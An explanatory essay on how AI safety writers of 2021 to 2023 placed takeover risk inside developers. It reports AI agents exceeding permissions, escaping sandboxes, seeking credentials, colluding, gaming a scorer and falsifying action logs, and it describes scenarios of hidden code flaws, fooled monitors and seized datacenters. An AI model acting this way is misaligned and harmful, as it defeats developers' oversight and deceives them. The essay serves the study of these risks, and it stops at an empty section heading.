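# How AI safety writing of 2021 to 2023 placed danger inside the developer, before public release

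## Training, internal use and public release

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that developed it. Engineers and researchers at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI often work with a newly trained large model for weeks or months before any customer can. From about 2024, policy researchers began to treat this period as a separate source of risk. Until then, policymakers had paid attention mainly to released products.

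From 2021 to 2023, researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, wrote stories in which an AI system takes power from within the company that built it. They also warned against giving models access to a developer's own computers and drew up plans to hand safety research to AI. They seldom used the term "internal deployment", and they used "deployment" in more than one sense. To follow their writing, a reader needs to know how a model gets from training to public release and what it can affect along the way.

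### The path of one model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026), a safety report issued by the developer, gives an unusually full account of how Anthropic trained, tested and used it. Anthropic first trained the model on text from the public internet, other datasets and material that other models had written. Further training then turned it into an assistant. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

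During training, a model can interact with its training environment. For programming tasks this is usually a sandbox, an isolated computer with some files and tools and little outside connection. Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's training and found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data from the internet that let it take a shortcut on its task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case the researchers saw, it used the connection only to complete the task.

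The developer's own staff use the model next. Anthropic had let employees start using earlier models as soon as a version looked ready. Because Mythos Preview was much more capable, the company added a 24-hour check to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against it from inside its own systems. During the check, only a small group could use the model while teams ran about a dozen quick assessments. One assessment replayed a week of real requests that employees had sent to coding agents, which are models that do programming work on their own. The teams found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals, and the model went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

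The most worrying behaviour appeared later, during internal use, when Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. The model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. It posted internal technical material on a public site, against the wishes of the employee it was working for. When a researcher asked it to stop one test job, it stopped everyone else's similar jobs too. The 24-hour check had caught none of the worst behaviours. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know the level of risk when it first gave its staff access.

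Such incidents can happen because an internal model works on the company's own machines. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or modify its production systems, while an internal research system might be able to do both. The internal system may also lack safeguards, since developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) write that an internal system might reach computing clusters, internal tools, the company's code, training data and the model's weights. Without limits, it might be able to change its own training and oversight, or those of its successors. They present this as plausible, because companies disclose very little about their internal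 arrangements.

Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos Preview in stages, first to external testers, including government organisations, and then to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It decided against general release, but two months later it released a newer model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations of the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and goes only to trusted partners. A released model can act on whatever computers its users connect it to. Anthropic still judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, but noted that general release opens new pathways to harm. The pathways examined in the card include undermining research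 at other AI developers and decisions inside major governments.

A model can stay inside the company for months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues, who also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. This internal period may get longer. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. The group is small, and several other participants thought the choice was too simple. One expected a company to hold back its largest model and sell cheaper models trained from it.

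### What "deployment" covers

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Their definition draws on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, which distinguishes deployment for the developer's own use from external deployment to the public or private customers.

Writers of 2021 to 2023 used "deployment" to mean either putting a trained model to real work for anyone, including the developer, or launching a product, so readers have to infer the meaning from context each time. Stix and colleagues found similar ambiguity in legal language. They examined more than 20 enacted and proposed texts from the United States and the European Union, and in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A few definitions explicitly include internal use.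 If a rule requires tests "before deployment", a developer might have to run them before the first employee uses the model, or might be free to use it in-house for half a year and test it just before launch.

Even the newer, narrower term "internal deployment" has unclear boundaries. Suppose a developer trains a model with an open internet connection, and nobody is using the model for work yet. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* reserves the term for systems that already perform tasks and generate value within the organisation, so this model is still in development. But it can reach the outside world, perhaps more easily than a finished model that staff use on a locked-down server. Safety rules that start to apply at internal deployment would not cover it.

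Apollo's definition of internal deployment covers systems available "exclusively" within the developer. A model that writes its developer's code therefore falls outside the definition once the company also sells it, although its work inside the company has not changed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects this wording because it may leave out many important systems. The paper instead defines internal deployment by "privileged tasks", those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. It calls models that outsiders cannot get "unreleased models" and treats them as a related but separate risk, because it is hard to assess what they can do, and so what a thief could do with them. The definition by task better fits the dangers that the writers of 2021 to 2023 had in mind, since a model with permission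 to edit training code can edit it whether or not the public has access to the same model. Apollo's wording does draw attention to the fact that nobody outside the company can check an unreleased system.

Definitions differ on whether a model is still internal once a developer shows it to a few outside testers. Read strictly, Apollo's definition stops applying once a single outsider has access. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, compares rival definitions. Acharya and Delaney still count a model as internal if the company gives a few external experts access, whereas Meta limits the term to models that only its own personnel can use. Acharya and Delaney's definition seems more sensible, since a few testers hardly change what the model can reach inside the company. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview are harder to classify because they used the model for their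 own security work, which brings them close to the "private customers" of the International AI Safety Report.

### Misalignment and takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Misalignment differs from an ordinary mistake and from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person asks. Training can cause misalignment because it strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Mythos Preview's forbidden downloads are a small example, since they helped the model complete its task in a way that the task's designers had tried to rule out.

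Misaligned behaviour varies in seriousness. Anthropic concluded that the incidents with Mythos Preview were attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means, and found no hidden goal behind them. But in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. Safety researchers worry most about concealment that serves a lasting goal. Stix and colleagues call this "scheming", which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

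In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans, by force or by stealth. They would need goals that conflict with human control, enough ability to prevail, and an opportunity, which a position inside an AI developer could provide. Stix and colleagues describe a company that unknowingly uses a scheming system to automate its AI research, while the system gathers computing power and access during its ordinary work. They also mention sabotage of safety research, misleading strategic advice to the company's leaders, and a system that gets its own weights copied out of the company. These scenarios remain hypothetical, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview in internal use found no overtly malicious actions or long-running strategic deception.

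A model can behave better on average and still pose more risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up harder climbs. Employees gave the model wider access and supervised it less closely because it was good at its work, so its rare failures could do more damage.

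### Three older ideas

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good placed the decisive moment at the design stage. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Humans would need to invent only the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good was hopeful about this and thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. His argument does not depend on the machine being released to the public. He does assume that each round of improvement makes the next one possible, and he gives no reason why improvements would not become harder to find.

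An obvious precaution is to confine such a machine. The engineer Eric Drexler held that people could confine superhuman systems, by rules or physically, and use their results safely. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that, given years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a system less able, and that competition would favour the more dangerous versions. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. In two text conversations of at least two hours each, he played a confined AI against a human gatekeeper who had resolved not to release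 it. He persuaded the gatekeeper both times and has declined to say how. He rightly calls the results anecdotal, since the trials involved two volunteers and no actual AI. Both sides assumed that the developer would want to keep the machine isolated, and gave less thought to a developer that connects it to the company's systems because it is useful there.

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book "Life 3.0" (2017) with a tale, reprinted in the magazine Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, about a company that uses its AI in secret. A group of employees, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus and makes it especially good at programming AI systems, because they accept Good's argument. It improves itself over a single day in a server room with no internet connection. That evening they "deploy" it, Tegmark's word for putting it to work earning money for them under false names. They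 later set up a media company, then technology firms that they own through intermediaries, and eventually a worldwide alliance that displaces national governments. The team avoids selling computer games and other software because it fears that Prometheus might escape through the code. Prometheus never escapes and, as far as the tale relates, does what the team asks. Its developers end up running the world, and Tegmark leaves open what they intend to do with it.

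## Takeover stories from 2021 to early 2022

In 2021 several AI safety researchers began writing takeover stories in more technical detail than Tegmark's tale of the Omega Team. They agreed that AI might take control from humans but disagreed about where the AI would be when it did. Some described AI working throughout the economy, long after its developers had started selling it. In one story the AI took over while the researcher in charge was asleep and it was still in training on a company's computers.

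### Control lost across an economy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. ("Multipolar" means having many powerful AI systems or owners instead of one.) His main story, the Production Web, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms turn it into "management assistants", which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff. Companies that hold back lose business to competitors, so nearly every industry adopts it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced almost all the workers at a group of companies that trade mainly with one another.

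These companies are hard to oppose because they make cheap goods in enormous quantities. Regulators enforcing competition law look for harm to consumers and find none. They also cannot trace payments in new digital currencies, and board members cannot tell whether their own companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time humans agree that the companies' goals threaten human survival, they depend on the factories for basic needs, and the factories are well defended. Production then uses up the farmland and drinking water. The story stops mentioning the firms that first sold the software long before this point.

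Critch retold the story with coding assistants in place of management assistants, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In the fastest version, a company releases open-source bargaining software on the first day, and early in the second year automated organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives it, and that pressure does not depend on any one participant. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can take the lead and the others keep going if one person wanders off. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". If he is right, correcting or shutting down a single AI system or company would not prevent the disaster, and societies would also have to ease the competition.

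Readers disagreed about how much Critch's post explains. One reviewer, who tells everyone they mentor to study it, still thought it assumed too much efficiency, since large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may resist automation. Another called it a distraction from the bigger danger of AI systems with goals of their own. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, asked in the comments why a company would ever harm its shareholders if its AI really served them, since such a company could be just as automated and efficient as the rest. His objection is strong, because Critch's story seems to need misaligned AI as well as competition. The story does include some misaligned AI, since the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training that nobody fully understands.

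In another of Critch's stories, the "flash war", two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and a malfunction in one system sets off mutual annihilation. Neither country has sold its system to anyone, so strictly speaking this is internal deployment, but the danger comes mainly from the threats the two countries have made against each other. Critch also tells a version in which humans read a faulty warning and order the attack themselves.

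A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" means that the AI systems pursue what their training rewarded, but the training rewarded the wrong things. In the story, AI has again spread widely before anything goes badly wrong. It runs factories, invests money, and designs military drones and new AI. People can check its work at first, but later they can judge it only by results, such as the balance of a bank account or the outcome of a war game.

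The early failures are easy to correct. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can make it look safe. People respond by penalising any fraud they discover and adding more audits, cameras and satellites. Each correction also trains the AI systems to keep every problem out of the reports. Eventually machines build and maintain the sensors, and humans have no independent way to check them. AI systems then corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the reports still look perfect.

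Christiano's story has no single moment at which a warning would have saved everyone. For a long time people can still shut the machines down, but a country that does so alone would fall behind its rivals militarily. People also stop listening to warnings because they can no longer tell real ones from false ones. Christiano did not offer the story as his forecast. He expected alignment to be easier and society to be less competent than the story assumes. In the story, roughly three years pass between a world that is already somewhat strange and the end. He thought faster change would make the situation much more frightening, mostly because people would have less time to solve the problems.

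### A forecast that stops before the takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021) one year at a time. He started with a plausible 2022, then wrote a plausible 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to try to avoid choosing an ending in advance. In the story, companies sell chatbots that people enjoy but rarely rely on for anything important. In 2026, AI assistants become good enough for serious work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly. Models that misbehave do so openly. For example, a model rewarded for long conversations stalls to prolong them, and its developer changes the reward.

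In this story, users constantly ask the publicly released chatbots what they are and what they want. Ignorant answers score badly in training, so the models learn a great deal about themselves and how their training works. The knowledge they gain from users' questions would be useful to an AI that wanted to deceive its developers.

In Kokotajlo's published story, nobody loses control of AI by the end of 2026. He later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he had stopped because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. The published story therefore leaves open where the takeover would have begun. He did invite readers to name any ability needed to speed up AI research or to take over that his 2026 AI systems lacked even in weak form.

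Much of the forecast has held up. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Clara Collier reviewed it with Kokotajlo year by year. He had been right about assistants that use the web and work for long periods, but had underestimated the number of chatbot users. He had been mostly wrong about propaganda, which he had expected to divide the internet into separate political territories. This record is a reason to take seriously his sense of how fast AI would improve and spread. It is weaker evidence for a takeover, which the 2021 story never reached. Kokotajlo did not publish a detailed takeover story until 2025, when he was lead author of "AI 2027", a scenario in which superhuman AI agents become able to take control from humans.

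### One training run

In March 2022 the essayist Gwern Branwen published *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story in which the AI escapes before anyone has put it to use. A researcher at a large technology company has to repeat an experiment to satisfy a reviewer, so he starts another run of HQU, a program that searches for better ways to build neural networks, and goes out for the evening. An international agreement requires companies to report training runs above a certain amount of computing, but his run falls below the limit, so he doesn't need to get approval or tell anyone.

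During the night HQU makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the improvements build on one another. At three in the morning it suddenly learns a new way to solve a whole class of problems. The change looks like a small bump on the graphs of its progress because they average over so many tasks, and nobody is watching them anyway. HQU now has a concept of itself as something that acts in the world and earns reward. It has read about "Clippy", a fictional AI that behaves well until it can pursue its own goal, and it concludes that an AI in that position could seize the computers that set its reward. HQU considers it very unlikely that it is such an AI, but the possible reward is so large that it begins to act like one.

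HQU can escape because it trains on live websites. The company wants agents that can handle any site, and it could not build copies of them all. HQU exploits a badly written web form and copies its weights to the computer behind it. Humans lose control at this point, less than a day into the run, while the researcher is still in bed. Over the following week, the copies steal cryptocurrency, rent computing power and take over about a billion devices, which they use to train a much more capable successor.

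HQU is still in development and does no work for the company, so safety rules that start at internal deployment would not cover it. Claude Mythos Preview has since got around network restrictions during its training, which is a mild version of one step in the story.

Branwen wanted to show how a sudden takeover could happen with known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. Many of the details come from real research, but the plot depends on many things going wrong at once. The narrator admits that HQU's breakthrough is partly luck, and the alarm that should detect stolen data never goes off. One reader asked why, if a modest run could produce such a system, slightly weaker ones had not already taken over. Branwen does not really answer this in the story. The low probability would be less reassuring, though, if companies started thousands of such runs and only one had to succeed.

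A second AI in the story, LevAIthan, has the opposite problem. A national laboratory has split it into many weaker parts that may communicate only in forms humans can read. LevAIthan recognises the danger and tells its overseers to press the emergency button. The managers who read the message have no authority to do that, so they rerun the analysis and start to audit it. Clippy's attack destroys LevAIthan before they finish. Vinge had expected strict safety rules to make an AI less able, but in this story they mostly delay the response.

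### AI that does research

HQU gets ahead through a lucky run. In August 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had described a more ordinary route to very rapid progress. His post *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or a collection of systems, and it need not match humans at everything else.

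Progress today depends on how many people are looking for new ideas, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. If they were as good as humans at finding better and cheaper ways to make more of themselves, more systems would produce more ideas, which would lead to still more systems. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, Karnofsky's loop can start with researchers of human ability, provided there are enough of them. Its speed is less clear, since research also needs experiments and computing power.

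The same post explains that PASTA might be dangerous because developers would train it by trial and error and understand little of what went on inside it. For example, successful technology often brings control of more electric power, so a system might score well whenever it gained such control. It might then come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and perhaps nobody would notice until it had become quite powerful.

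Karnofsky expected PASTA to emerge from many AI systems, each with its own source of revenue, that together would eventually do all the work of research. This is closer to Critch's economy than to Branwen's laboratory. Karnofsky did not say who would use PASTA first, but his argument implies that an AI developer would have a strong reason to use it on its own research first. PASTA could do AI research, and the developer already has the model, the computers and the staff who can judge the results. It can put every improvement straight into its next model. A customer with the same access might be a competitor and could use it to catch up.

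The loop can therefore run without a public release. A company might still sell access to a model while using it internally, because the next model costs a lot to train. Half the researchers in the 2026 interviews expected companies to keep such models internal. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) built a takeover scenario around a single company that uses its model for research.

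Karnofsky continued to write about dangers that arise after wide release. In a later post, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, developers train AI systems out of every deception they catch and then release them around the world. Some of the systems embezzle money. The developers correct that too, which teaches the systems to avoid detection, much as people in Christiano's story do with their cameras and audits.

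### Gradual dependence or a sudden gain

| Story or argument | Date | Where humans lose control | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, Production Web | March 2021 | Across most industries | Yes, as business software |
| Christiano | April 2021 | Across the economy and the armed forces | Yes, in general use |
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | Nowhere by 2026; takeover planned for 2027 | Yes, as chatbots and assistants |
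| Karnofsky, PASTA | August 2021 | Not specified | Probably, as many separate products |
| Branwen | March 2022 | In one company's training run | No |

Much of the disagreement is about how far one AI system can pull ahead of all the others. HQU gains so much ability in one night that it doesn't need anyone to trust it. If many systems improve at a similar pace, as in Critch's and Christiano's stories, none of them can overpower the rest of the world. They become powerful because people give them jobs, money and weapons, which requires the systems to be widely used. Critch accepted that a single AI could cover the Earth with factories, but thought this outcome was more likely with many competitors, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

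The speed of events matters less than it may seem, since even Critch's fastest story, which takes little more than a year, runs on software that anyone can download. Christiano also considered AI systems that have some unrelated goal and behave well in training only to gain power later. He thought they would usually cause failure at an earlier stage, because they would only have to keep people from taking back the resources the systems controlled, not corrupt every sensor.

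Since then, AI has reached the public through a long series of products, as in the economic stories and much as Kokotajlo expected. No training run has produced anything like HQU's leap. But developers sometimes fail to foresee what a new model will do, as happened at Anthropic with Mythos Preview.

Where the failure happens also determines which safeguards could help. Critch's management assistant would probably pass a test before public release, because it does what its buyers want and becomes dangerous only when whole industries depend on it. In Branwen's story, the same test would come too late. The only rule that applies during training is a limit on computing power. A run above the limit would need a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, so the researcher, who has a deadline, stays below it.

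## The warning about AI with access to its developer's computers, June 2022

In Branwen's story, the AI escapes during training, before the company has given it any work. In his June 2022 post *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described an AI that takes control while working for its developer. Root access is full administrative control of a computer, including the power to change what its users see. Shlegeris credited his main example to Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, who gave his own version in an interview a year later.

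### One change to the company's code

The AI in the post is already very useful, but it still depends on human researchers for some of the thinking. Its work includes writing code for the data centre where it runs. In one of its changes, it hides a weakness that it uses to gain control of every computer there. It can then intercept the instructions that staff send to those computers and alter the information the staff get back.

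The staff notice nothing and continue their research with the AI's help. Over the next month they train more models, and the AI becomes more and more powerful. It is then strong enough to act openly, securing its data centres against physical attack and building many factories. Shlegeris writes that if the AI kills everyone, it probably does so at this stage, when the humans have already been without real control for a month.

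Shlegeris uses "catastrophic" to describe an action that would be unacceptable even if the AI took it very rarely and otherwise did what its developers wanted. Most programming mistakes are not catastrophic in this sense, because someone can repair the one program in ten thousand that an AI breaks. But if the AI takes over the data centre once in ten thousand tasks, there may be nobody able to repair the damage.

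### Why the act could be easy

The argument starts from the AI's work as a programmer. A developer whose AI programs well has an obvious reason to use it on its own systems, and an AI that edits a data centre's code could plant a flaw in it. Shlegeris assumed the AI would have this access, which was still largely a prediction in 2022 but has since come true. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI now writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

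The decisive act is also relatively easy. Human attackers already plant flaws in software and use them to take over computers, so the AI might need only the skill of a good human hacker. Shlegeris calls the act zero-sum because stealing a computer, unlike building one, only changes who controls it. The AI takes over machines that its developer has already bought, installed and connected to power.

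The AI can take control of its developer's computers long before it could win an open conflict, because staff who don't know they have lost control will not resist and will keep supplying it with computing power. It can then gain strength slowly, over many actions. Shlegeris accepts that the AI must eventually be able to defend its data centre and overcome human opposition.

The weakest part of the scenario is the month of secrecy. Changing a piece of code once may be easy, but deceiving a company full of engineers for weeks is much harder. They compare results, measure how much computing each job uses and check one system against another, so every faked result has to agree with all the rest. The post does not explain how the AI would manage this. It also does not argue that the AI would want control, since it is about how a misaligned AI would get it.

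Shlegeris contrasts his scenario with one in which an AI works out how to build microscopic machines out of molecules, an idea associated with Drexler, and pays someone online to make the first ingredients. That AI has to solve a scientific problem that humans have not. A sceptic can reply that no AI will manage this soon, or that people will first have years of practice with weaker systems. These replies offer little reassurance about Shlegeris's scenario, in which the AI only has to be a good programmer with access to its developer's computers.

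The easier version also calls for different precautions. Discussion of information security at AI companies in 2022 mostly concerned human thieves, such as hackers working for a foreign government, who might copy a model's weights. Defences against thieves keep unauthorised people out, but the company has authorised the AI Shlegeris describes to change its code. Someone would have to check the AI's work for sabotage, even though the company uses it largely to save its programmers time.

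### Low stakes and high stakes

Shlegeris connects the scenario to Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes situations. In a low-stakes situation, any small number of an AI's decisions matters little, so its developers can let it make mistakes, look at the results and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can do irreversible harm before the developers can retrain the AI. Writing code for a data centre is high-stakes if one change can give the AI control of the machines, even though most errors in code are easy to fix.

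To study the high-stakes problem separately, researchers assume that they can reliably tell whether a proposed action would be catastrophic, but that checking takes a lot of work. A team of experts might need several days to examine one action, for example. The developers could not examine everything the AI does this way, so they would need an AI that avoids catastrophic actions even when nobody is checking.

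Shlegeris describes an AI that could cause humans to lose much of their control by making a few small changes in the wrong place. This confuses some people, who say that an AI able to take over the world in a single action must be extraordinarily powerful. Its developers could then ask it for a few extraordinarily helpful actions, such as solving the alignment problem, and check only those. Shlegeris answers that his AI is not nearly powerful enough to save the world in a few actions.

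The developers therefore need a lot of ordinary work from the AI before it makes them any safer, and any piece of that work might contain the one dangerous change. This explains why a company could face this danger with a model that seems far from superhuman.

### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied in the comments that the example was too narrow. An AI might instead break into a computer elsewhere, get a stranger to buy computing power for it, persuade a researcher to give it a larger share of the existing data centre, or threaten someone who could provide such resources. Habryka guessed that reaching the internet would generally be easier than taking over the data centre. Shlegeris accepted almost all of these alternatives and thought they supported his point. In each, the AI takes someone else's resources and uses them where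 humans cannot watch or interfere.

Habryka also questioned the emphasis on zero-sum actions, since an AI might trade for computing power. Shlegeris replied that whether such a trade is zero-sum depends on what the AI offers. If it spends its developer's money on outside computers, it is still taking something from its developer. If it sells an invention worth trillions of dollars, it has created something new, but he expected the first kind of deal to become possible sooner.

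Habryka made a more serious objection, that the story assumes too much caution. He expected the least careful developer to give its AI something close to root access anyway and to put it in charge of its own training. People would keep giving the AI more resources unless it was openly hostile. Such an AI would have no need to hide a flaw in the code. Shlegeris's scenario does assume that the developer keeps some control for the AI to steal. Anthropic's employees came to trust Claude Mythos Preview more over time, which fits part of Habryka's prediction, but the company kept safeguards, including monitoring the model and publishing what went wrong.

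Habryka added that preventing this kind of takeover would not be enough, because a later AI, much cleverer than any human, might kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon or with the nanotechnology that Shlegeris had set aside. Shlegeris replied that he was asking which dangers remain once developers can reliably judge an AI's actions. He argued that if an AI could do something so powerful in one action while humans were still in control, they could have it do something equally powerful for their benefit and check that one action carefully. His reply answers Habryka's worry only if people can judge the plans of an AI much cleverer than they are.

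Shlegeris later wrote that he referred to the post constantly but wished he had described the typical catastrophe as "either escaping from the datacenter or getting root access to it". A year after publication, he thought the two about equally likely. He sometimes called them escaping "out of" and "into" the data centre. An AI that gets out is beyond its developer's reach but has to find computers and money. An AI that takes over from within keeps some of the best computers in the world and the help of the people who run them, though those people can still cut the power if they find out. Limits on network connections might stop an AI from getting out without preventing it from taking over from within.

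### Shulman's version in 2023

Shulman described the takeover from within at length in June 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He reasoned backwards from a scenario in which AI-controlled robots are shooting people. Training should have punished any step in that direction, so the developer's means of controlling its AI must have failed earlier. Those means are all software, including the program that adjusts a model's weights in response to human feedback, the tools for examining the model's internal workings, and any lie detector that researchers may one day build. An AI that takes over the computers running this software can change the safeguards.

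The AI could do this by hacking the servers it runs on, or by leaving weaknesses in the systems it helps design for the next generation of AI. Shulman gives a stronger reason than Shlegeris for treating the developer's own computers as the decisive place. Those computers supply the AI with computing power and also hold everything meant to detect its misbehaviour.

Shulman assumes that there are many AI systems and that they all have the goal of taking over. Safety plans that use one AI to supervise another fail if both have this goal. The assumption is demanding, because a single system that reported the others could expose the plot. It is more plausible if a company runs many copies of one model, since they share whatever flaws its training produced.

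Once the safeguards have failed, people see what Shulman calls a "Potemkin village", a false front that hides the real situation. They receive good reports, believe they have solved alignment and go on improving the AI. The AI has no need to escape, and may do best to stay where it is and let humans pay for its growth, because giant data centres are limited in number and their owners and governments know where they are. In Christiano's story of 2021, a similar false picture builds up across a whole economy. Shulman thought that humans could lose control at the developer, perhaps quite early.

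The AI would still be vulnerable because people could physically destroy its servers. Shulman describes two ways it might protect itself. It could act early by stealing money, hiring people who don't know whom they are working for, and designing a biological weapon to threaten people with. Or it could wait while countries that fear one another build robot factories and largely automated armed forces, which would someday disobey a government's order.

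Patel suggested that such scenarios may be beside the point, because a strong chess program will beat you even though you can't say how. If you could, you would play as well as it does. Shulman answered that people can still know something about how strong players win. They first build a better position, then turn it into captures. Similarly, people can name the kinds of steps an AI could take, and see that taking over its servers would help with most of them, without knowing which weakness it would use. He also thought governments should restrain the race between AI companies, because companies only months apart would each be tempted to take risks that a company with a secure lead could avoid.

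### The worry in 2026

METR, an outside research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies themselves used the models. METR then asked what the models could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions and whether the companies would stop them.

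METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a 2024 term for agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. They could therefore plausibly have taken the first step Shlegeris described, but not kept it secret for a month. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

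Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if success was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, skills an AI would need to deceive a whole company for a month. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power.

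METR also tested whether an AI could put up the false front that Shulman had feared. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. Current models do their hard thinking in written words that monitors can read, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This protection would weaken if future models could reason at length without writing anything down.

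A few weeks later, agents at OpenAI gained administrator control over parts of the company's research systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, mainly a research model that it did not intend to release and that only a small number of staff used. Separately, in July 2026, agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has published a technical report on the events.

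OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late June an alert led staff to the agents' activity, but they decided the test did not have to stop. In early July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, but testing resumed two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within a week. OpenAI connected it to its agents only on 20 July, after a new alert about activity on its systems. The company admits that some early signs could have prompted a quicker response. The agents in the test were running without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, which the company reports would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe.

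At OpenAI's invitation, researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' goals and their behavior towards one another. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated through a message board they set up without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. These findings make Shulman's assumption that separate AI systems would work together against their developer's rules look more reasonable.

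The agents' aim was much smaller than a takeover. Many had tasks that a mistake had made impossible to solve, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records they evaluated. People rely on such records to find out what an agent has done, so this comes close to the faked information in Shlegeris's scenario, even though the agents were trying to fool a program rather than a person.

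The agents were also taking a test when they escaped, whereas Shlegeris's AI is doing its developer's everyday work. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it was able to stop them. It had shut down nearly all use of the research model and closely related models by 23 July, though it found and shut down one more version six days later. This is consistent with METR's finding in May that agents could not withstand a determined effort to remove them. The outside investigators did not examine the agents' control of OpenAI's own systems, which is the part that most resembles the 2022 warning, so the account of it comes from OpenAI.

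## Ajeya Cotra's scenario of July 2022

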